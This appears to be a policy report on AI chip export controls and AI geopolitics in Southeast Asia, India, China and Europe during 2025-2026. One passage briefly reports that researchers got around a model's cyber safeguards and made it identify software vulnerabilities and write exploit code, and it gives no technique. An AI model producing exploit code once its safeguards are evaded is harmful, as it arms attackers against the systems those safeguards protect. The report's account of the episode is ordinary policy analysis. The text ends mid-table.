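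Weak capacity is only part of the explanation, because a government can ask a data center who its ten largest customers are without tracing a Cayman Islands company. Malaysia's trade minister said only in November 2026 that the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

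### What the neighbors promised

JD Supra's *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries* reports that Malaysia and Cambodia agreed to match American import restrictions imposed for security reasons, if Washington asks, and to cooperate on export controls, sanctions and investment screening. Vietnam and Thailand agreed to similar areas of cooperation in less detailed deals.

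| Country | Who provides cloud services and data centers | What it promised Washington | American license for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but also Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei | Cooperation on export controls, in a July 2025 joint statement | Needed since November 2026 |
| Thailand | Amazon, but also Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei | Cooperation on export controls and sanctions | Needed since November 2026 |
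| Vietnam | Mostly Vietnamese companies such as Viettel and FPT, which rents out Nvidia chips | Cooperation on export controls and sanctions | Needed since 2023 |
| Philippines | Local companies such as PLDT, as well as Alibaba | Military cooperation, announced with a July 2025 tariff deal that included no published terms on export controls | Not generally needed |

Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia all promised in 2025 to cooperate on export controls, but by the end of 2026 all three needed licenses to buy chips. The Philippines made no such public promise and can still buy chips without a license. Washington seems to have judged countries by how likely their chips were to end up in China, and the Philippines has far fewer data centers than the other three. Washington may also have trusted the Philippines more because it is an ally that hosts US forces.

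Fulcrum considers Singapore's export controls the strongest among the three countries it compares, but Singapore got no better treatment than the others. So far, governments have little reason to think that stricter enforcement would earn them easier access to chips.

### Did they align, or comply when they had to?

It is easiest to tell whether a government shares Washington's aims or only wants to avoid punishment where American law and American enforcement differ. A government that shares those aims would probably look for diversion without being prompted, while one that only wants to avoid punishment would probably act against the companies Washington names and wait for instructions about the rest.

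Malaysia's conduct in November 2026 mostly fits the second description. On the 18th, three days after Washington released its new rule, the trade minister said that data centers should comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 projects once it was officially informed of the requirements. On the 24th, the day after the blacklisting, the ministry said it would tell data centers not to host or serve the seven companies on the American list. The advice did not cover other companies that might be doing the same thing.

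Some of Malaysia's other steps went further. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs officers and other enforcement agencies would help review past shipments. The review could find cases that the American government does not know about. But Malaysia announced this step, too, only after the American rule, sixteen months into its own permit system.

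Singapore more plausibly acted for its own reasons. It brought charges under its own fraud law 21 months before the American blacklisting, and asked for more American help than it got. It has more to lose than most countries from a reputation for false paperwork, because so much of its income comes from trade and finance. Out of self-interest, it would probably prosecute such cases even if Washington no longer cared about them. Neither country tried to stop Chinese companies from renting chips before the United States did.

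The November rule makes it riskier to wait for instructions. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and threatens them with import restrictions, wider license requirements and a lower status in the American export system (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Malaysia may regard its trade agreement as void, but it could still face trade penalties over export controls.

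Shipment records would help to show how much smuggling the region's governments have missed, provided they track where the goods go and not just who is billed. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed about 18% of its sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, because many companies handle their purchasing in Singapore for data centers elsewhere. Customs data on servers entering and leaving Malaysia would be more useful than billing figures, especially alongside data on electricity use. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 such servers need roughly 100 megawatts. If Malaysia had imported that many and the data centers that bought them were drawing only 50 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to look for the rest. Some would be in storage or waiting for a grid connection, which inspectors could confirm by visiting and checking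 serial numbers.

None of this would detect an unlicensed rental, since every server would be where it should be. Inspectors need customer contracts and ownership records to find one. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get an American license. It would be evidence of alignment if, by then, Malaysia or Thailand had checked its operators' customers and reported some that Washington had not named. Records of permits that Malaysia refused before November 2026 would be stronger evidence, because it would have made those decisions without a new American rule to obey.

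## India's move from a restricted tier to the American coalition

The AI Diffusion Rule put India in the same middle tier as Malaysia, but Washington left India off its list of newly restricted countries in November 2026. By then India had belonged to Pax Silica for nine months. It had turned away from much Chinese technology years earlier, for its own reasons, so joining changed its policy less than one might assume from the date. A tariff dispute with the United States probably delayed its entry. India has gained American goodwill and a spoken assurance about access to technology, but no published chip allowance and, so far, no signed trade deal.

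### From the middle tier to Pax Silica

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given India, with 1.4 billion people, the same basic cap on AI chips as Estonia. Washington withdrew the rule before exporters had to comply, so the cap never stopped a shipment. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, writes that the cap held back India's ability to train large models, and that President Trump is now "effectively upgrading" the country. But India could buy AI chips without a license before January 2025 and still can, so the upgrade mostly returned it to its 2024 position.

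India did not join Pax Silica when it began on December 12, 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed the American declaration that day, and Qatar and the UAE followed in January, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India's tariff dispute with the United States is a more convincing explanation for its absence than its lack of advanced chip production. Qatar makes no advanced chips either, and India joined soon after the two governments began to settle the dispute. On January 29, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said he looked forward to welcoming India in February. India signed in New Delhi on February 20, during an AI summit it was hosting.

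### The tariff dispute

| Date | Trade | Chips and AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Washington puts India in the middle tier |
| May 2025 | | Washington withdraws the rule |
| August 2025 | American tariffs on Indian goods reach 50%, half of that for buying Russian oil | |
| October to December 2025 | Tariffs stay at 50% | Google, Microsoft and Amazon announce large Indian investments; Pax Silica starts without India |
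| Early February 2026 | Washington cuts the rate to 25% and promises 18% | The two governments agree to trade more AI chips |
| February 20, 2026 | The US Supreme Court strikes down the emergency tariffs | India joins Pax Silica |
| November 2026 | Washington proposes 25%, or 17% if India signs a deal | Washington restricts five more countries' access to chips, but not India's |

The Russian oil tariff had nothing to do with AI. Washington removed it after Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to stop buying Russian oil, according to Roy's *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026). Thompson Hine's *President Trump Lowers IEEPA-Based Tariffs on India* (2026) dates the cut to February 7, nine days after Helberg announced India's entry. No published document made membership a condition of lower tariffs. The tariff cut and India's entry look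 like parts of one reconciliation, and it is hard to say which was given in return for the other.

The court ruling, which came within hours of the signing ceremony, removed the 18% rate that India had negotiated and the legal basis for the tariff threat behind it. The president responded with a 10% levy on all countries, The Wire reported. If India had joined Pax Silica only to escape tariffs, it now had less reason to stay. Malaysia disowned its trade agreement the next month, but India kept negotiating and sent senior officials to a Pax Silica summit in June. India's staying is only weak evidence that it wanted to be a member, because leaving would have offended Washington and brought India almost no benefit.

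India still faces a renewed tariff threat despite joining the American coalition, and its trade deal with the United States was unsigned as of December 3, 2026. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said the two sides had finalized the deal more than once but had to redraft it because American law kept changing, according to the Times of Oman's *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress* (2026). The latest American proposal, described in Business Standard's *India-US trade deal close to completion* (2026), would set the tariff on Indian goods at 17%, one percentage point below the rate promised in February.

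### What each side obtained

The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) lists what India offered in February. India would cut or abolish tariffs on all American industrial goods and end import licensing that delays American computer equipment. It also "intends" to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. A White House fact sheet first called these purchases a commitment. Devdiscourse's *India-US joint statement remains basis for interim trade agreement* (2026) reports that the White House removed that wording after a controversy in India.

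The purchases are behind schedule. India imported $38.5 billion of American goods between April and October 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. At that pace it would buy about $66 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion that the statement implies.

On export controls, India promised only "cooperation". Malaysia had agreed four months earlier to align with every unilateral American control in force. India may have won the softer wording because of its size, or Washington may have worried less about India because Chinese companies were not renting large data centers there.

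In return, the statement said the two countries would "significantly increase" trade in AI chips, without giving a number. A separate AI partnership, which India signed along with the Pax Silica declaration, is just as vague. Its text, printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), describes cooperation on "access to compute and processors". In June, 35 countries endorsed a statement with many of the same phrases, so India's terms were no longer distinctive.

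India's most useful gain may be an assurance from that June summit. Its officials had complained that Washington could suddenly cut off AI systems that Indian public services had come to rely on. The concern was pressing because the United States had just restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said afterward that the Americans had mentioned an understanding that they would not cut off technology once they had provided it. "I think that was an assurance," he added, according to *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026). Neither government seems to have published the understanding, and a later administration could easily ignore it.

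India brought the American coalition a large market, many engineers, and a possible alternative to China in mineral processing and electronics. Its membership was also a political success for Washington, because India has long avoided blocs. But IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026) reports that the administration was still calling India a "potential" comprehensive partner in June, so the fuller relationship had apparently not yet been established.

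### American data centers and a public chip pool

The largest American investments came before the reconciliation. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, with about a gigawatt of capacity. In December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years for cloud computing and AI, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses, not only data centers. The three companies announced this total of $67.5 billion while Indian goods faced a 50% tariff and India was outside Pax Silica. They evidently did not need either problem solved before committing, though they may have expected the two governments to reconcile.

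At the February summit, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*. Much of this was Indian money, as the conglomerates Reliance and Adani had announced about $210 billion between them, to be spent over seven to ten years. It will take years to see how much of the money companies spend.

India also subsidizes computing power. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Private cloud companies, not the government, buy the chips and rent them to approved startups, universities and public bodies, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill. The average price is about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

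The original target was 10,000 chips. Bidders in the first round, in January 2025, offered 18,693, including 12,896 H100s, and by the end of the year the pool had grown to about 38,000. In February 2026, Vaishnaw announced another 20,000. For comparison, Nvidia's plan for South Korea, which has a twenty-seventh of India's population, involves 260,000 newer chips.

Nearly all the chips in the pool are American designs, mostly Nvidia's. India assembled the first 38,000 before it joined Pax Silica, so membership cannot explain how it got them. The AI Diffusion Rule might have made the pool harder to enlarge. 38,000 chips of this kind would have used up much of a middle-tier country's allowance of roughly 50,000 H100s, and private Indian buyers would have needed the rest.

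The pool has given India some models of its own. The government lent 4,096 H100s to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, which presented two models trained from scratch in February 2026. The larger has 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Both are built for Indian languages and are much less capable than the best American and Chinese systems. India could fall back on them if a foreign supplier withdrew a model, but they would not help if the United States stopped selling chips. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) argues that India should think less about applications it can run on other countries' infrastructure and more about what the world needs from India. An Indian product that American companies could not do without would protect the country better than Krishnan's assurance.

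### Chinese apps, investment and models

India began restricting Chinese technology two years before the American chip controls. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indians died. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat, on grounds of sovereignty and security. By the end of the year it had banned more than 250. In May 2021 it approved 5G trials without the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

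India had begun limiting Chinese investment slightly earlier, in April 2020, when it started requiring government approval for investments from any country with which it shares a land border. The government said it wanted to stop foreigners from buying Indian companies cheaply during the pandemic. The deadly clash at Galwan two months later helps explain why the rule lasted. In March 2026, a few weeks after joining Pax Silica, India relaxed the rule for investors in which Chinese shareholders hold small, non-controlling stakes, and promised faster decisions on some investments in electronics manufacturing.

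India has treated Chinese models more leniently than Chinese apps. On January 30, 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model caused American technology shares to fall, Vaishnaw said India would soon host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers. A model hosted this way need not send anything to China, so it avoids the main problem India cited when it banned apps like TikTok, which send users' data to companies that Beijing can give orders to.

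Private companies followed through on the minister's announcement. Krutrim, an Indian AI company, put DeepSeek's models on its cloud within days, and the data-center company Yotta launched a chatbot based on one. The government does not appear to have launched a national DeepSeek service of its own, and it put its money into Indian models instead. The finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office devices. The inclusion of ChatGPT, an American product, showed that the ministry was worried about confidential documents being sent outside it, whichever country they went to.

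### Border conflict or autonomy?

On one account, India's conflict with China had decided which side India would take before Washington asked. India's bans on Chinese apps are the best evidence, because they came before the United States tried to ban TikTok or had a chip policy for India to join. China is also Pakistan's main arms supplier, which would give India reason to distrust it even if their shared border were quiet. This account explains why Chinese companies play so small a part in Indian AI infrastructure, but not why India was still outside the American coalition in December 2025, five years after the Galwan clash.

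The other account is that India takes what it wants from Washington and avoids exclusive commitments. Tran thinks India can align "without loss of autonomy" because it has a place in both Western technology networks and the diplomacy of developing countries. India's diplomacy offers plenty of support for this account. In the week it joined Pax Silica, India also persuaded 88 countries, including the United States and China, to adopt its declaration on AI (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In September it hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, and their declaration objected to unilateral tariffs (Hindustan Times, *Terror, tariffs and AI*, 2026). At the Pax Silica ceremony, Helberg had condemned "weaponized dependency", plainly with China in mind (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*,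 2026). At the BRICS summit, with Xi Jinping in the room, Modi warned of the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" (Dash, *BRICS Summit 2026*, 2026), a phrase that could apply to Chinese mineral licenses or to American chip licenses.

But declarations commit India to little, and its more consequential choices lean toward the United States. It did not become a founding member of WAICO, although Russia and Indonesia did. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, warns that staying out could leave India isolated and suggests that security concerns or existing alignments may explain the decision. Pakistan's signature, recorded in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), is another possible reason. A government that wanted equal ties with both powers could have joined both WAICO and the American coalition,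 as Kazakhstan did.

India therefore hedges little between the United States and China in AI. It can fall back on Chinese open-weight models, but it has no Chinese chip supplier or cloud company in reserve. Its independence comes from its own models, its size, and its ties to Russia and Europe. The border conflict seems to explain what India refuses from China, and India's wish for autonomy explains why it has promised Washington so little in writing. China still has leverage over India because it supplies industrial inputs such as rare earth magnets. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) calls India's membership of Pax Silica "a new dilemma".

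India and China resumed direct flights in October 2025. Under either account, India would let in more Chinese business if relations kept improving, so a thaw would do little to show which account is right. Better evidence would come from cases in which Washington asks India for something that India's own quarrel with China does not require.

The trade deal could test whether autonomy matters more to India than distrust of China or fear of tariffs. If the final text binds India to follow future American export controls, as Malaysia's did, and India signs without resisting, autonomy matters less. If India holds out for "cooperation" and accepts the 25% tariff, autonomy matters more. An American demand to keep Chinese open-weight models out of Indian data centers would be a clearer test, since India has already decided that it can tolerate those models.

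In the opposite case, the United States would cut India off while the border was still tense. If Washington withdrew a model that Indian hospitals or ministries use, despite what it told Krishnan, a government guided mainly by fear of China would protest but stay close to the United States. A government guided by a desire for autonomy would move those services to Indian models, or to Chinese ones on Indian servers, and might look for chips that don't need American permission.

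## Is American supply dependable, and does China offer a substitute?

American AI supply became less predictable in 2025 and 2026, but China did not become a real alternative source of chips. Foreign users lost access to the best American models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and Washington reversed itself on selling two Nvidia chips to China. Yet Huawei's reported offers to foreign buyers in 2025 were for only a few thousand chips each. Governments have more reason to hedge than they did in 2024, but hardly any more ability to do so on hardware.

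### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rules stopped it from selling them the H800. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing performance, which kept it under the American limits, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. The H200 matches the H100's processing performance and has more memory. Washington blocked sales of each chip to China and later allowed them. Each time, Beijing then discouraged or restricted purchases.

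| Date | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20, which stopped sales | |
| July to September 2025 | Agreed to license the H20, then arranged to take 15% of the revenue | Told companies to avoid it |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow the H200 | |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing H200 applications one by one, and put a 25% tariff on the chips | Restricted imports |
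| August 2026 | | Let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number |
| November 2026 | | Still withheld approval for large-scale imports |

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the number of licensed buyers was growing but hardly any chips had arrived. The first deliveries came in August. Washington allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, but they had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

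By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so only Beijing was still blocking them. The 600,000 chips together have about twelve times the processing performance that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country buy over three years. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping any. At roughly $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s. If the estimate of 600,000 is not too high, most of the Hong Kong stockpile was either unsold or sold in other quarters.

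These sales made Washington's offer less valuable to countries that had given up Chinese business. G42 removed its Huawei equipment by 2024 and got its first large chip approval in November 2025. A month later, the president said that Chinese companies could buy H200s. G42's chips were newer and better, but it had removed the Huawei equipment partly to get access that Chinese competitors did not have.

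The Trump administration has defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology instead of Huawei's. By that reasoning, the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools still make sense, because China has to buy good chips if it cannot make them. But the arrangement is still no fairer to ASML, and SK Hynix could complain as well. Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control official who resisted SK Hynix's request to equip the Dalian plant, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

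Still, the H20 and H200 reversals deprived no friendly country of chips. The rule of November 2026 is more direct evidence about American reliability, because it put new license requirements on five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Morrison Foerster notes that the government filed the rule on November 16 and put it into force on November 19, with a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already in transit. The public could comment only afterward. BIS also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so a government that had built ties with the Commerce Department may have been talking to the wrong officials.

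### The June 2026 cut-off

Until June 2026, American restrictions applied mostly to hardware. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their best models before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Around the same time, Anthropic said it would give governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most capable model.

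On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for defending their own systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

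The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, the order kept allies from using an ability already available in a Chinese model that anyone could download.

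The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On June 26 OpenAI released it to only about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI described this more mildly, as a limited preview at the government's request, and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. The model was new, so nobody lost a service they were using, but foreign companies and ministries had to wait, and Washington had influenced who got access first.

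Access to Anthropic's models returned in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Anthropic describes these partners as American organizations. The department lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. Washington later dropped its limits on OpenAI too.

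Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

A second cut-off might last longer. In June, American companies lost access to the models along with everyone else, and more than 170 technology executives signed a letter against the order within two days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, Washington could cut off foreigners but not Americans, and would probably face much less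 pressure at home to reverse the decision.

### How allied governments reacted

Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain had been in Pax Silica since its first day, so the refusal is evidence that siding with Washington does not secure access to the best American systems. At that week's G7 summit in France, Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. India later received its spoken assurance against sudden cut-offs, which has not yet been tested.

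Other leaders spoke of buying elsewhere. Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models from companies that could "just flip the switch" overnight. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option". A European Commission spokesperson was more careful, acknowledging that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

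On June 16 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French AI company Mistral, according to *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026). Governments rarely choose a supplier in four days, so the decision was probably well advanced before the cut-off. Much of Europe's move away from American technology had started earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Parliament had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft. The EU had launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative in early June.

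The cut-off gave these projects more political support. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, notes that politicians as far apart as the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty. European researchers disagreed about how to achieve it. The Decoder reports that some wanted large joint investments in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access to American models through contracts and trade policy. A trade agreement between governments might have helped in June, but a contract would not have, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers.

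A Brookings commentary argued that the cut-off badly damaged Washington's own strategy by undermining the administration's program to export American AI. Yet few governments reduced their commitments to Washington. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, within about two weeks of the order. Brookings notes that France at first opposed joining, and that middle powers turn to American-led groups by default because they have not built one of their own.

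### How many chips Huawei can spare

Huawei does not publish its output of Ascend AI chips, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. A few months later the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's stock of processors that TSMC had made for it through an intermediary and that it could still package into finished chips. Analysts also count differently, because the 910C contains two processors and the older 910B contains one.

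Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. By its specifications, a 910C has about four-fifths of the processing performance of an H100 and about a third of that of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's that year and 4% in 2026, even on generous assumptions about production. Huawei may have beaten these forecasts. In August 2026 James wrote that Chinese-made chips had cornered the Chinese market.

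That success leaves little for export. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies' demand for computing power is still growing, and Beijing is pushing them toward Huawei by holding back Nvidia's H200. Any Malaysian or Saudi buyer therefore competes with Chinese companies for the same chips. To win over middle powers with hardware, Beijing would probably have to let in more Nvidia chips or make its own companies wait.

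The publicly known offers were small. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about purchasing 910B chips, in the low thousands per country. None had signed a deal, and the Emiratis had shown little interest. Each 910B has just over a third of an H100's processing performance, so 3,000 of them equal roughly 1,100 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single company in a middle-tier country could have imported more than that every year without a license.

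Huawei also makes a larger system, the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its 910Cs. SemiAnalysis calculated that it has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip Blackwell system and uses about four times the electricity. The electricity use would put off many buyers, but perhaps not a Gulf state with cheap energy. However, Huawei was reportedly offering foreign customers only remote access to systems in China. A customer that accepted would rely on Beijing much as Anthropic's foreign users relied on Washington.

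### The American warning about Ascend chips

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on Chinese AI chips. The department first said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, but soon replaced this with a warning about the "risks" of using them.

The guidance, more detailed than either announcement, named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and presumed that they fell under the foreign direct product rule and so required an American license. If nobody had obtained one, anyone who knowingly bought, moved or used the chips might also be breaking American law. Beijing replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A cloud company in Bangkok with American and Chinese customers could face legal trouble whether it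 used Ascend chips or avoided them because of the guidance.

Malaysia gave an early sign of the guidance's effect. On May 19, six days after it came out, Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that the country would run Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. The next day her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explanation. The trade ministry then said the project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

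American pressure is a plausible reason for the withdrawal, since David Sacks, the White House adviser, had cited the announcement as proof that Chinese AI systems were spreading. But if Huawei's statement was true, Teo may have announced a government project that did not exist, and the ministry would have had to correct that anyway. Either way, Malaysia publicly distanced itself from a few thousand Huawei chips within days, when it could import Nvidia's without a license.

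### Whose chips and cloud companies countries use

Offers and announcements show what suppliers want to sell, but not what countries have. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, examined what was available to rent from nine leading public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market, extending a method from an earlier census of six. Cloud companies divide their data centers into regions, and the researchers recorded the regions where customers could rent AI chips. For each country, they then asked how much AI computing power is on its territory and the nationality of the companies that own the data centers and of those that supply the chips.

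Deloitte reports that only 34 countries had any public AI computing power, and only 24 had chips suited to training models. American and Chinese companies managed about 90% of that computing power. Most of the chips were Nvidia's, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

The study has limits that matter for hedging. It leaves out private data centers and government supercomputers, so it would miss much of what a company such as G42 has built for itself. It also excludes public cloud companies outside the nine, including most national ones. Most of the largest cloud companies are American or Chinese, so this sample probably raises the 90% figure, and Deloitte goes too far in applying it to "all AI compute". A list of cloud regions is also a better guide to what customers can rent than to how many chips are there. But Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, gives similar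 shares for AI infrastructure as a whole, with 75% for the United States, 15% for China and less than 5% for Europe.

A country can look independent on one of the three questions and dependent on another. India's public chip pool, for example, is Indian on the first two questions but American on the third. Indonesia has both American and Chinese cloud companies, so it could move some work from Amazon to Alibaba after a dispute with Washington. But it would gain less independence than it seems if Alibaba's local servers also used Nvidia chips. Big American cloud companies are designing their own AI chips to rely less on Nvidia, but this only gives Indonesia another American supplier.

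### More wish than room

American unreliability has made governments spend more on their own computing power. Deloitte predicted that they and their partners would commit more than $100 billion to it in 2026, and that companies outside the United States and China would double their share of the world's AI computing power to about 20% by 2030. But a government that reacts to an American cut-off by building a national data center usually buys the chips from Nvidia, an American company. Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of chips for such national projects in 2025, and TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts its share of the market for AI processors at 88%.

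American companies also sell "sovereign" products that let a country keep its data at home and run more of the system itself. Stanford HAI, a research institute, finds that offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase local control but often only "reconfigure" dependence. A hospital in Lyon might be better protected against an American company reading its files, but the company would still need the US government's permission to send replacement chips.

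Doubts about Washington have therefore increased governments' desire to hedge much more than their ability to do so. They have some room to hedge in cloud services, where they can choose local, European or Chinese operators, more in models, where they can fall back on Chinese open-weight ones, and almost none in chips. The American warning about Ascend chips may even have reduced their ability to hedge, as may the November 2026 rule, which favors American companies over local ones in the five countries it added.

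A country can protect itself against an American cut-off by buying chips in advance. Access to a model on an American company's servers can end in an evening, but chips already in a local data center keep working after Washington stops exports. Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea build joint reserves of AI chips for this reason. A reserve could keep hospitals and power grids running for several years, though on aging hardware. This protection may weaken if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, a bill before it in April 2026. Chatham House notes that the bill would make companies verify that exported AI chips stay in authorized locations. The aim is to catch smugglers, but a government stockpiling chips in case of a cut-off might not want Washington to know where they are.

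## Does using Chinese models mean siding with China?

Using a Chinese model usually does not mean siding with China. A government that downloads one and runs it outside China gives Beijing very little leverage, and most people who use Chinese models chose them without any government's involvement. Singapore and the UAE adapted Alibaba's Qwen models for national projects in late 2025 while siding with Washington on chips. A government takes a bigger risk if it relies on a Chinese company's app or online service, because the company can see what users send and can switch the service off. Export rules that China proposed in October 2026 may push foreign users toward these apps and services.

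### A Chinese model in an American data center

Suppose a ministry downloads an open-weight Chinese model to summarize tax appeals. It runs the model on Nvidia chips that it rents in a local data center owned by an American cloud company.

The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves. Software that the ministry controls loads them, feeds in each appeal and collects the summary, all inside the data center. Beijing therefore cannot read the appeals, and neither it nor the developer can alter or withdraw the ministry's copy. The ministry still has to take precautions, such as refusing to run unfamiliar code that comes with the weights, and it needs more precautions if the model works as an agent that can browse the internet or send messages.

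Washington has more power than Beijing over this arrangement. It could refuse a license for replacement chips, or order the American company to stop serving the ministry, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026. The ministry could copy the model to another data center, but would need to find one with suitable spare chips.

The ministry could instead pay for access to the same model on the developer's servers, or let its staff use the developer's chatbot app. Either choice would send the appeals to a Chinese company, and Chinese law requires companies to help the state with intelligence work.

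| How the ministry uses the model | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
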